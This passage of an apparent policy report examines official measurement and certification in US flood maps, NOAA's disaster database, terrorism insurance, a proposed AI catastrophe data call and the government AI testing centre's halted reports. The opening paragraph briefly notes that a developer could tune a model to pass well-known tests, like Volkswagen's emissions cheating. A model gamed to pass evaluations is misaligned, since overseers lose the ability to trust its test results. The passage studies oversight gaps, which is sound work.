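Scientists could also check Zou's satellite readings against ground monitors, since both measured particles in the same air. There is no trusted official reading of AI risk to check an outside estimate against. Outsiders also need access to test a model, whereas nobody needs permission to measure the air from orbit. The developer can change the model after the test or tune it to pass well-known tests, much as Volkswagen set up its cars to pollute less during emissions tests than on the road.

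Governments could still copy the schedule that allowed Mu and colleagues to find missing days. If a test centre had to publish a result within, say, 60 days of every major model's release, outsiders would easily notice a missing result. They could then check whether results went missing more often when the developer had itself warned of new dangers. But only a few major models are released each year, so it could take a long time to distinguish evasion from ordinary delays. A rule like the Acid Rain Program's would work sooner. Regulators would give any model without a result the worst recent grade, and nobody would have to prove why the result was missing.

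## Flood maps and disaster costs that American insurers take from the government

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) draws the country's flood maps and runs the National Flood Insurance Program. The program sells about 95 percent of residential flood policies in the United States, so the maps affect almost the whole market. By law, a town that wants a smaller flood zone has 90 days to appeal.

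The government entered the flood insurance market because private insurers had left it. *Flood Risk Mapping and the Distributional Impacts of Climate Information* (Weill, 2023) recounts that insurers couldn't predict floods or the damage they would cause, and that their market collapsed after the Mississippi flood of 1927. Congress created the federal program in 1968. At first it charged flat rates regardless of risk, according to *Testimony of R.J. Lehmann to the Senate Banking Committee*. From 1973 it used maps to assign each property to a zone and charged by zone.

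The most important zone is the "100-year floodplain", where FEMA puts the chance of a flood at 1 percent or more each year. The name makes floods sound rarer than they are. Over a 30-year mortgage, a house with exactly that risk has about a one-in-four chance of flooding at least once:

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26

Owners inside this zone must buy flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage, and new buildings generally must stand above the height FEMA expects the water to reach. Until 2021, the zone also determined much of the price of insurance. Between 2008 and 2019, the average policy cost $1,012 a year inside the zone and $419 outside it, so neighbours on either side of the line could pay very different prices for nearly the same risk. In 2021, FEMA introduced Risk Rating 2.0, which is meant to base each property's price on its own risk. The zone still determines who must buy insurance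 and where towns restrict building.

### Appeals and delays

Congress wants FEMA to review its maps every five years, but in 2017, 63 percent of participating communities had maps older than that. Wilson and Kousky (2019), in *The Long Road to Adoption*, measured how long counties took to adopt a new map once FEMA had released a draft. Counties took 531 days on average, and a quarter took more than 659. FEMA expects the first stage, before appeals open, to last 90 to 150 days, but it took 291 on average. The real delays were probably longer, because the study left out 366 cases that were still unresolved.

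Wilson and Kousky couldn't tell how much of the delay came from opposition and how much from technical work. Either way, a long appeal has advantages for a town, because the old map stays in force and builders can keep using it. The news outlet NOTUS reported in 2025 that Key West, Florida, still had maps based on studies more than 30 years old. In 2019 FEMA had proposed new maps that showed more than 2,000 existing buildings at risk of serious flooding, none of which had been marked as risky before. Monroe County appealed in 2021 and asked FEMA to exempt almost all of the city centre from the insurance requirement. Four years later FEMA still hadn't ruled on the appeal, so the agency was responsible for much of the delay in Key West.

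Some appeals are justified. The statute, available on govinfo, allows an appeal only on the ground that FEMA's elevations or zones are scientifically or technically incorrect. A town may have better measurements of its land, or a new levee. New Orleans took many homes out of the flood zone after the Army Corps of Engineers spent heavily on levees, floodgates and pumps. Andrew Nerbun, the mayor of Mequon, Wisconsin, told NOTUS that the city's 2024 map leaves out readings from a federal water gauge that suggest a lower risk.

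Nerbun also suspects that FEMA wants more homeowners to pay into its struggling insurance program. FEMA has a conflict of interest, because it both draws the flood maps and sells the policies. But Weill found that new maps added about 1 million properties to the flood zone between 2005 and 2019 and removed 2.4 million, which suggests that FEMA was not enlarging the zone to find customers.

Of the 332 jurisdictions that completed the appeal stage in Wilson and Kousky's data, 96 won a revised map. Those 96 had higher incomes and more college graduates than average. After the study controlled for other differences, education still predicted a revision but income did not, and the odds of a revision were 2.3 times as high on the coast. An appeal requires expensive engineering work within the 90-day appeal period, which many poorer towns can't afford.

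Lea and Pralle (2021), in *To Appeal and Amend*, compared draft flood maps with the versions in force and found that changes had removed a net total of more than 20,000 buildings from flood zones. Changes were more common where homes were newer and more expensive. Individual owners can also ask for exemptions. Beth Tellman, a flood scientist, writes in the Nelson Institute's *The New Gerrymander* that FEMA approves almost 90 percent of these requests and has granted more than 420,000 since 1985.

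A high approval rate doesn't prove that FEMA is too lenient, because owners with weak cases may not pay an engineer to make them. Tellman considers most changes justified, but she describes an exception at a former golf course in Houston, where developers wanted to build homes for about 900 people. The engineering study behind the change showed water flowing uphill, away from the site. The development flooded during Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

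Even an appeals process that approved only valid claims would make the zone too small. Suppose a draft map puts 1,000 houses in the zone, which is the right total, but 100 of them are safe and 100 houses outside the zone are in danger. Owners of the safe houses appeal, and 80 win. Nobody outside the zone appeals, because nobody there wants to pay more. The number of mistakes drops from 200 to 120, but the map now has 920 houses in the zone when 1,000 are in danger. To avoid this, FEMA would have to look for the missing houses itself.

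In July 2025 a flash flood killed more than two dozen people at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp in Texas. FEMA had earlier agreed to remove some of the camp's buildings from the flood zone. Michigan Public's *New data reveals FEMA missed major flood risks at Camp Mystic* (2025) reported that maps by First Street, a private climate-risk company, put at least 17 structures in the path of the water, more than FEMA's maps did. A larger FEMA flood zone would have made the danger harder to overlook, though people would still have had to evacuate the cabins.

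### Why the official and private counts differ

First Street began publishing flood estimates for the whole contiguous United States in 2020. Weill compared these estimates with FEMA's old and new maps, using the same list of residential properties.

| Residential properties in the 100-year floodplain (millions) | FEMA, 2005 | FEMA, 2019 | First Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas covered by each source | 7.2 | 6.7 | 14.8 |
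| Only areas that FEMA had mapped in both years | 6.3 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

*Not in a FEMA Flood Zone?* (Yu, 2026) makes a similar comparison, citing an estimate of 14.6 million properties, about 6 million more than on FEMA's maps. The gap is smaller here, probably because a different set of properties was counted.

FEMA's maps mostly cover flooding from rivers and the sea. First Street also models heavy rain that collects before it reaches a river, and the effects of rain, river and coastal floods that coincide. It includes expected climate change, while FEMA relies on past data. FEMA has also mapped only about a third of the country's streams. But missing maps can't explain the whole difference, since about half of it is in areas that FEMA had mapped in both years.

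Lobbying doesn't explain most of the errors in FEMA's flood maps. By First Street's estimates, 1.7 million of the 2.4 million properties that FEMA removed from the flood zone belonged outside it. FEMA left out another 5.2 million that belonged inside, mostly because of flood risk from rain. Homes in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents were more likely to be wrongly left out.

Weill attributes the omission to cost and technical difficulty. Rain models need detailed data on land, soil and local storms, and FEMA was already running an estimated $4 billion mapping project, one of the most expensive public mapping projects in history. This explanation is good for the early maps but has been weaker since 2020, when First Street showed that a nationwide rain model was possible. Still, FEMA was discussing how to add rain flooding, and there is no evidence that it preferred not to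 know.

Since then the government has made the maps harder to improve. NOTUS reported that the second Trump administration cut about a quarter of FEMA's staff and abolished the Technical Mapping Advisory Council, an outside group that had pressed the agency to describe flood risk better. FEMA says it is revising some maps, which takes at least 18 months, according to ABC13 Houston's *FEMA flood maps cause 'misunderstanding' among some homeowners, leaving millions without insurance* (2026). The cuts affected the whole agency, so they don't show that anyone wanted to hide flood risk in particular.

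First Street's model has weaknesses too. It estimates damage from water depth using a method that FEMA developed, and researchers are still unsure how well that method works. Weill treats First Street's count as the true one when scoring FEMA's maps, but this is a practical assumption.

### What the maps did to insurance

About one household dropped its flood insurance for every five properties that a new map moved out of the high-risk zone, and about one bought a policy for every five moved in. The insurance requirement explains some of this, but people just outside an enlarged zone, who were not required to buy insurance, also bought more of it. They apparently took the map as information about their own risk. Because FEMA removed more properties than it added, Weill estimates that the new maps reduced the number of policies nationwide by about 100,000. Correct maps could be worth more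 than $20 billion a year to households, though that figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

Mulder (2021) notes that the federal flood insurance program insures nearly $1.5 trillion of property and long based its premiums on outdated maps. The government and its customers bore most of the resulting pricing errors because private insurers sold so few policies. Some private insurers had built their own flood models but did not publish them. An insurer with a better model than the government's can pick out the customers the government overcharges. Suppose two houses in the same zone have expected flood losses of $400 and $1,600 a year, and the government charges both owners the average, $1,000. A private insurer can offer the first owner a policy for $600 and still have $200 for expenses and profit. The government keeps the second house and loses an average of $600 a year on it.

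An official price that is too low also keeps competitors away. Wilson and Kousky cite a Congressional Budget Office finding that federal premiums in coastal counties were well below expected costs. A private insurer that knew the real risk there could not have matched the price. An uncertain insurer would normally add a surcharge, but outdated data didn't lead to one here because the government was selling the policies and absorbing the losses.

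Risk Rating 2.0 removed part of this subsidy. NOTUS reported that premiums have more than doubled since 2020 in many high-risk areas. The number of federal policies fell by nearly 9 percent in about a year, according to the Maxwell School's *Pralle Discusses Federal Flood Insurance, Flood Maps in Grist Article* (2022), although Americans in flood zones had been reluctant to buy insurance long before the reform. Because more accurate pricing made insurance more expensive for many of the people most likely to need it, a government that wants voters to have cheap insurance has a reason to leave the maps unchanged.

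### The disaster database that NOAA stopped updating

Insurers also use federal records of what past disasters cost. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American weather and climate agency, kept a list of every storm, flood, drought, freeze and wildfire since 1980 that caused at least $1 billion of damage after adjusting for inflation. Its scientists combined more than a dozen public and private sources to estimate each disaster's total cost, including uninsured losses. As a simplified example, if insurers paid $600 million after a storm and had covered 60 percent of the damaged property, the total was about $1 billion, enough to put the storm on the list.

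Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* counts lost business, the cost of fighting wildfires, and damage to buildings and their contents, vehicles, roads, crops and power lines. It leaves out health care costs, harm to nature and any value for lives lost. The page warns that costs are rising partly because more people and property are in dangerous places, so the list alone can't show how much climate change has added.

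In May 2025 NOAA stopped updating its billion-dollar disaster database, though the old figures stayed online. The agency cited "evolving priorities, statutory mandates and staffing changes", according to FOX Weather's *Billion-dollar disaster database gets new life with Climate Central*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Adam Smith, who had led the work for more than a decade, said he had left NOAA voluntarily in April after facing pressure to stop working on it. The administration was also proposing to eliminate most of NOAA's research division.

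NOAA's decision was non-measurement in this report's terms, and the case for calling it evasion is fairly strong. The agency had produced the figures for decades, and the administration had a motive to stop them, because it was attacking mainstream climate science and the list was a popular way to show the cost of extreme weather. Staff cuts are a real alternative explanation, but by Smith's account the pressure came before he left, so his departure can't have been the original reason. The evidence is still much weaker than for the reactor study, where officials wrote down their motives. Here it consists of one scientist's account, an official statement that explains little, and the administration's other actions.

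Climate Central, a non-profit research group, hired Smith, took over the dataset in July 2025 and published it on 22 October with the same methods and the full archive. Policymakers, insurers and members of the public had used the original, according to a Grist report that FlowingData (2025) quotes.

In January 2026, after the new list's first complete year, *Billion-dollar disasters hit near-record in 2025* (Harvey, 2026) reported 23 events, the third-highest number on record. Ten months later, 2025 was no longer in the top three, because Climate Central had started to list expensive wildfires individually and six of them in 2020 moved that year up to second place. Climate Central's *Billion-Dollar U.S. Wildfires*, published in November 2026, put the total since 1980 at 453 disasters and $3.2 trillion. The new wildfire data accounted for part of the increase from 431 disasters in March.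 Climate Central announced the change, but anyone who compares the list with NOAA's last version needs to allow for it.

### Did losing federal data raise premiums?

People in the insurance business have warned about losing federal data. Word & Brown's *No Data, Higher Premiums*, an opinion piece from March 2025, predicted that insurers would charge everybody more to be safe, cancel policies and leave some regions with no coverage. Perera, the head of Roots, which sells AI to insurers, listed weather records, crime statistics, traffic accidents and workplace safety among the federal data at risk, and recommended investing in AI as part of the answer. Both warnings are plausible, but neither includes measurements of premiums, and Perera's company could profit if insurers took the advice.

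No study has yet shown that the loss of NOAA's updates raised anyone's premium. A large effect would be surprising, because an insurer pricing a house needs the chance of a fire or flood at that address, which a national list of disasters doesn't provide. Insurers could also get annual disaster totals from Munich Re, a reinsurer, and from the brokers Aon and Gallagher Re. Losing the weather observations or flood claims behind the list would matter more. Even then, researchers would have trouble separating the effect from other reasons premiums rise, such as the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, the costliest American disaster of that year. They could compare insurers that rely on federal data with insurers that have their own, in the same places over the same period.

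The clearest measured change in premiums followed Risk Rating 2.0 and came from using better data rather than from losing data.

### What private data can replace

Climate Central replaced the disaster list within months because the method was public, the lead scientist was available and donors would pay. It still depends on the government for much of its data, including FEMA's flood claims and disaster aid, the Agriculture Department's crop payments and NOAA's storm records. If agencies stopped collecting these, Climate Central could keep publishing totals, but with more guesswork. Private groups collecting data on AI risk have no public archive of this kind to start from.

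Private estimates also differ, even for disasters that have already happened. NOAA's original assessment of the 28 disasters of 2023 was lower than the estimates from Gallagher Re, Aon and Munich Re for 12 of them, and within their range for the other 16. Estimates of future floods depend on many more assumptions. When an insurer keeps its flood model secret, a customer with a high quote can't tell whether the house is likely to flood or the model is wrong. *Deep Dive into FEMA Flood Maps*, published by the private insurer Neptune Flood, argues that companies like Neptune can assess individual properties faster than FEMA and close the gap in coverage. A public test of such models against actual claims would be better evidence than an insurer's own description of them.

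First Street is more open and publishes its estimates. Weill reports that more than 30 federal agencies and government-sponsored enterprises use its model. But a private map has no legal force. A bank must use FEMA's map to decide whether a borrower needs insurance, much as Argentine bonds were tied to the official inflation rate even when private price indexes differed.

Insurers can usually buy or build a substitute for missing government data, but small towns and households are more likely to go without. In June 2026, after floods in Michigan, CBS News' *FEMA flood maps left Michigan homeowners unaware of risk* reported that about two-thirds of the country's streams, rivers and coastlines were still unmapped. FEMA reasonably gives priority to populated areas because its budget is limited, but this means new houses may go up in rural places without an official warning. FEMA's maps are the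 only source of flood information in some places, according to Wilson and Kousky. Mequon, with about 25,000 people, has no flood modellers on its staff and had to hire an engineering firm to challenge its map. A town that suspected its map understated the danger would face the same cost, and its residents would pay higher premiums if it won.

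## Terrorism insurance that depends on an official declaration

In American terrorism insurance, an official decision after a disaster helps determine who pays, whereas flood maps help determine who buys insurance beforehand. The federal government shares insurers' losses only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the event as an act of terrorism. No Secretary had certified one by September 2026, as Hemenway (2026) reported in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*.

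Before September 2001, insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks, insurers left the market, excluded terrorism or raised premiums steeply, according to *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). Many lenders require terrorism cover, and a property industry group counted nearly $16 billion of stalled or cancelled building projects in 17 states.

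Insurers had little basis for setting a new price. Terrorists choose their targets and change their methods, so the probability of an attack was itself uncertain, a problem called ambiguity. Losses from terrorism are also correlated, meaning that they hit many policyholders at once, so spreading the risk among them gives little protection. A single attack on a business district can produce simultaneous claims for damaged buildings, lost trade and injured workers.

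### How insurers and the Treasury share a loss

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002 and meant it to last about three years. The Act requires insurers to offer commercial customers terrorism cover, which customers can decline, on much the same terms as their other cover. The government charges nothing in advance for its promise to pay.

After a certified attack, the Treasury pays only if the industry's insured losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer first bears a deductible equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned on eligible policies the year before. The Treasury then pays 80 percent of the rest:

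federal payment = 0.8 × (insured loss − 0.2 × last year's premiums)

Neither insurers nor the government have to pay for insured losses above $100 billion a year.

In a hypothetical case, an insurer earned $500 million in eligible premiums last year, so its deductible is $100 million. An attack costs its customers with terrorism cover $400 million and its customers who declined the cover $100 million. The policies of those who declined exclude terrorism only if the Treasury has certified the act.

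| $ million | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with terrorism cover receive | 400 | 400 |
| Customers without it receive | 0 | 100 |
| Treasury pays | 240 | 0 |
| Insurer pays | 160 | 500 |

Certifying the attack saves this insurer $340 million. Customers who declined terrorism cover are better off if the attack is not certified, because their ordinary policies then cover it as they would any other explosion or fire.

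The Treasury also saves $240 million by not certifying, which looks like a conflict of interest because it both makes the decision and pays. But after an attack of this size, it must later collect 140 percent of its payment, or $336 million, through surcharges on commercial insurance policies. By the 2020 figures, full recovery applies to insured losses of up to about $41 billion. Taxpayers would have much more at stake in an attack that cost $80 billion. The Congressional Budget Office expected that a 2026 bill extending the program would reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion, according to the Congressional Record (2026). A Secretary who wanted to avoid a sudden expense or an unpopular surcharge would still have a reason not to certify.

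### Who decides that it was terrorism

Before certifying an act of terrorism, the Treasury Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. Until 2015, the law required the Attorney General and the Secretary of State to agree to the certification. The act must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States or certain places abroad, and be part of an effort to coerce the population or influence the government. It must also cause more than $5 million of insurance losses, and it generally can't be part of a war that Congress has declared. The law makes the Secretary's decision final, so an insurer can't challenge it in court.

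A small difference in wording can greatly change how much the government pays. The $5 million minimum refers to "insurance losses" and the $200 million trigger to "insured losses". Treasury officials told auditors that losses policyholders bear themselves could count towards the minimum but not towards the trigger. GAO's companion report, also called *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), gives the example of an attack that causes $290 million of losses, $100 million of which policyholders bear. Under the Treasury's reading, insured losses are $190 million, so the government pays nothing. If the policyholders' share counted, the government would pay $112 million. Six of the 12 insurers and other industry representatives that GAO asked were unclear about some part of the distinction.

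### The Boston Marathon bombing

On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. President Obama called the bombing an act of terror the next day. The Treasury looked into it but never announced that it was doing so or that it had decided not to begin a formal review.

The decision was probably correct. Massachusetts insurance officials put insured losses on eligible policies at $2.1 million, so policyholders would have had to bear another $2.9 million themselves for the total to reach the $5 million minimum. But insurers didn't know the total at the time, and some couldn't tell whether the Treasury considered the losses too small or doubted that the bombers had the required motive.

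Most of the five insurers that GAO interviewed said similar silence from the Treasury after a future attack could leave them unsure which claims to pay. An insurer that pays a customer without terrorism cover may find out later that it owed nothing. If it waits for a decision, it may break a state deadline for paying claims. Its own reinsurers may wait too, because some reinsurance contracts also define terrorism by the Treasury's decision. All five insurers wanted the Treasury to communicate better after an attack like the Boston bombing.

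Non-certification benefited businesses that had declined terrorism cover, because their insurers couldn't use an exclusion that depended on certification. The Treasury had no money at stake, since the losses were far too small for any federal payment. It also had no written certification procedures until after the bombing. Although the Treasury withheld information, the lack of a procedure explains the non-certification better than evasion does.

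### Thirteen years of requests for a deadline

When the Treasury asked for comments in 2015, seven of the nine replies supported a deadline, but it refused to set one. Treasury officials argue that attacks vary too much for a fixed timetable and that they need time to collect accurate information. That is a fair objection to deciding within a week, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury couldn't tell insurers that it was looking at the Boston bombing, or later that the losses were too small.

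Under a 2016 rule, the US Treasury must publish a notice within 30 days after the Secretary begins a review. But the rule sets no deadline for beginning a review, and officials can investigate internally and stop without telling anybody. Britain's Treasury has 21 days to decide once Pool Re, the terrorism reinsurer, requests a formal review. The limit was ten days until 2015, when the government extended it to give the police more time.

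GAO also found that the Treasury and its contact office at the Department of Homeland Security understood the office's job differently. The Treasury expected the office to gather intelligence from the rest of the department, but the office thought it only had to report whether an attack involved certain anti-terrorism products, whose makers it protects from lawsuits. In December 2021, the Treasury signed agreements with Homeland Security and the Justice Department on how they will work together. The Treasury had also agreed to GAO's recommendation that it tell the public when it is considering an event, but GAO still lists the recommendation as only partially addressed, and the Treasury had no progress to report in December 2025.

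In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 for a bill that would set deadlines for the Treasury. The Treasury would have to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and decide whether to certify the event within another 90 days, or up to a year after the damage if it lacked information. In its report to Congress every two years, it would also have to explain why it hadn't certified events it had announced during the previous calendar year. APPA, a trade association for public power utilities, reported that the Treasury had asked for more flexibility in the timetable and got it. The Secretary could still choose when to begin a review. If the Treasury argued that an internal inquiry was not yet part of "determining whether to certify", it could avoid announcing a review of another attack like the one in Boston.

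The House then passed the Senate's simpler bill on 8 December 2026 and sent it to President Trump (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*). The bill extends the program from the end of 2027 to 2034. The deadlines are meant to go into the annual defence bill instead (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2026, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Floor Statement in Support of Bipartisan Bill*). Congress had a reason to renew the program early. When it briefly lapsed at the end of 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators automatically removed terrorism cover across the country, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (Office of Senator Crapo).

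### Cyber insurance and the question of who attacked

Insurance against hacking can also depend on an official statement. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and wiped their computers. The drug maker Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack.

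Merck's property insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey court ruled against them in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The judges held that the exclusion applied to military action, not to an attack on accounting software used by civilian companies. The attack had already been officially attributed to Russia, so the insurers' problem was the wording of their policies. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024. The food company Mondelez sued its insurer, Zurich, over a similar $100 million claim, and they settled in 2022.

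In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cover, told its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies. From March 2023, new policies also had to set out how the insurer and customer would decide whether a state was responsible. The Lloyd's Market Association's 2021 model clauses relied mainly on whether the government of the country where the affected computers were located had blamed another state. While that government was deciding, the insurer didn't have to pay. If the government took unreasonably long or declined to decide, the insurer had to prove state involvement with other evidence. In 2023 the association added versions without this procedure, so insurers and customers could rely on ordinary rules of proof.

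A government that names the attacker may therefore cost its own companies their insurance payments. It may also have to reveal how it knows, or respond to the attack in some other way. Investigators need time, and criminals and spies can use the same tools. These are good reasons for delay, and no evidence has emerged that any government has withheld an attribution to protect insurance claims. But a company with a pending claim has reason to hope its government says nothing, while its insurer has reason to want a public accusation. Similarly, after a bombing, insurers benefit if the government officially declares it terrorism, and customers without terrorism cover benefit if it doesn't.

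The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the terrorism program can cover cyber policies. Insurers told GAO that they still didn't know which cyberattacks would qualify, because it's hard to trace an attack to a person, let alone establish the motive. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) argues that the program doesn't suit cyber risk and that Congress should create a separate one. Without one, a company's cyber policy could exclude a serious attack for being too closely linked to a foreign state, and the terrorism program could exclude the same attack for not meeting the Treasury's definition of terrorism.

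### Estimating the cost of an invented attack

The terrorism program has been much better at producing loss estimates. Each year, the Treasury requires insurers to report their premiums and the terrorism cover they have sold, and in most years it also asks what they would have to pay after a hypothetical attack. Congress ordered this "data call" in 2015, thirteen years after it created the program and committed the government to paying part of the losses. The first one, in 2016, was voluntary (Insurance Journal, 2016).

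Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe this year's scenario, in which terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over several data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, they attack a large cloud-computing company with malware, and service takes up to a week to return. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings affected. Each insurer can then look up which of its customers are nearby, estimate their claims for property, lost business and disability, and work out how much it and the government would each pay. An outside firm combines the answers, so the Treasury receives totals without company names.

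In August 2026, Carpenter and colleagues proposed a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Officials would write the scenarios, and insurers would have their actuaries estimate the damage, which existing AI war games don't do systematically. Carpenter and colleagues report that the whole terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year, though that figure presumably leaves out the time insurers spend on their answers. They also report that at least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond to the program's data call. By comparison, 57 firms took part in the scenario exercises at Lloyd's in 2023.

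The high response rate makes the loss estimates look more complete than they are. Insurers with less than $10 million of relevant premiums don't have to take part. GAO reported in 2020 that the Treasury also excused many others from the attack scenario because they had less than $1 billion in both relevant premiums and net worth. The 92 larger insurers still answered it, and they held about 80 percent of the market in 2018.

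Insurers' answers may also be inaccurate. For an imaginary attack on San Francisco, they estimated total losses of $39.7 billion. Insurers would pay about $17 billion in claims and recover $4.4 billion of that from the government. Policyholders would bear the other $22.8 billion, more than half the loss. Treasury officials couldn't verify that figure and suspected that insurers had understood the question differently and overstated it. Some insurers replied that large businesses in prominent buildings do choose to bear large losses in exchange for lower premiums. If this figure is uncertain even for an imaginary bombing in a known place, estimates for an AI disaster will be rougher.

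An insurer knows where its customers' buildings are, but it may have no list of which customers rely on a particular AI model, directly or through a supplier. An AI data call would therefore have to start by finding this out. The answers could be useful even if the damage estimates were poor, because insurers would learn how many of their customers a single faulty model could harm at once.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI disasters, unlike a bomb at a known address, could be global and could trigger one another. They answer that much of the damage, such as a cloud failure or an epidemic, would resemble events that insurers already study. They also expect actuaries to make the least plausible scenarios less frightening. Actuaries can do this for the damage, but in the data call they assume that the attack has happened and don't estimate how likely it is. A premium depends on both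 the damage and its likelihood, and the Atomic Energy Commission's experience with its reactor study shows how little a worst case means without a probability. An AI data call would be more useful for deciding how much capital insurers need and setting the limits of a backstop than for pricing an ordinary policy.

The Treasury also chooses the scenario. An agency that promoted AI could ask about foreign terrorists every year and never about a failure of a popular American product. Congress could reduce this risk by having an outside panel choose some of the scenarios and by requiring the Treasury to publish the totals.

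### What an AI backstop would need certified

Suppose criminals send an AI agent into a payroll company's network, and it erases the records of thousands of employers. The criminals want money, so the attack isn't terrorism under the Act. If they have ties to a foreign government, the employers' cyber insurers may refuse to pay as well. A backstop for AI losses that copied either rule would make the employers wait for a finding about the criminals' motive or nationality, although neither affects how much the employers lost.

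A simpler test for certification would be whether insured losses from one event had passed a set amount and an AI system had carried out the harmful actions. The nuclear insurance rules similarly defined a serious accident by radiation doses and numbers of casualties. AI's role would be harder to establish than a radiation dose, because investigators would need logs from the developer and from the company that ran the system, and these might be incomplete. Investigators should not have to prove that the damage would have been smaller without AI, because ordinary malware might have done the same thing and nobody could settle the argument.

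The Treasury could make the payments, but a different body should decide whether an event qualifies. The Commerce Department's test centre has relevant expertise, but the department also promotes the industry. A small independent board with the power to demand logs would have less reason to avoid an embarrassing finding. Before any incident, it would need written agreements with the security agencies that set out what each office is responsible for.

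The NotPetya attribution took almost eight months, and an investigation of an AI failure could easily take as long. Employers with no payroll records can't wait that long. The law could require insurers to pay valid claims on the usual schedule and use certification only to settle what the government owes the insurers. This would work only if policies didn't use the same certification to define their exclusions. Small insurers might also need an advance from the government while the board investigated.

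The board would need a deadline, perhaps the 90 days in the House bill, and a rule for what happens if the board misses it. Under the House bill, the Treasury can't certify an event after the deadline, so a Secretary can refuse by doing nothing. An AI law could instead treat an event as certified unless the board publishes a reason to reject it by the deadline. The government would then sometimes pay for losses that AI didn't cause, but it could recover the money through surcharges, as the terrorism program already does.

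## The US government's AI testing centre stops publishing

A board that certified AI disasters would probably want advice from the Commerce Department's testing centre, which examines advanced American models, often before release. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviews. It kept testing models and publishing reports about Chinese ones.

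### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

The Biden administration set up the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. On 30 October, President Biden had signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results. The requirement applied to models trained with over 10^26 calculations, which was more than any known model had used at the time.

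President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This was non-measurement, because the government gave up test results it had been entitled to collect. But he did it openly, and in a later order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), he took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. His dislike of regulation explains the decision at least as well as a wish not to know the results. The public lost little directly, since the companies had reported to the government, not to the public.

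In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that many people expected CAISI to move from AI safety to speeding up AI, but that it kept testing models. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

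The public saw full reports on only a few of the centre's evaluations. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After the renaming, the centre's published evaluations focused on Chinese models, with two reports on DeepSeek models and one on Kimi K2 Thinking. These five reports are about one in eight of the total, but the total may not include the three on Chinese models, because the centre doesn't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download.

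Test results on American models had mostly stayed private under both presidents, probably in large part because of the contracts. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. The instruction of June 2026 therefore stopped fewer reports on American models than the news coverage suggested.

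### A director and a web page disappear

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, and dropped him within days. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a department official said the department had decided on a different direction while Burns was still joining. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who directs NIST, has also run the centre since then.

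On 11 May the Commerce Department's announcement of the three new testing agreements disappeared from its website, and the department gave no explanation. The link led first to an error message and later to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

The two episodes show that the White House could remove the centre's director at will, and that the department could delete a public record without saying why. They don't show that anyone disliked a test result, since Burns did not stay long enough to publish one and the announcement contained none.

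### The order of 2 June and the instruction to stop

Trump gave the most sensitive tests to the security agencies in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June. The agencies had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to choose the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models qualify. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

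Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't provide for publishing them. It also doesn't mention CAISI, and only requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model", provides no new money, and could miss important models if their developers decline to take part.

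On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

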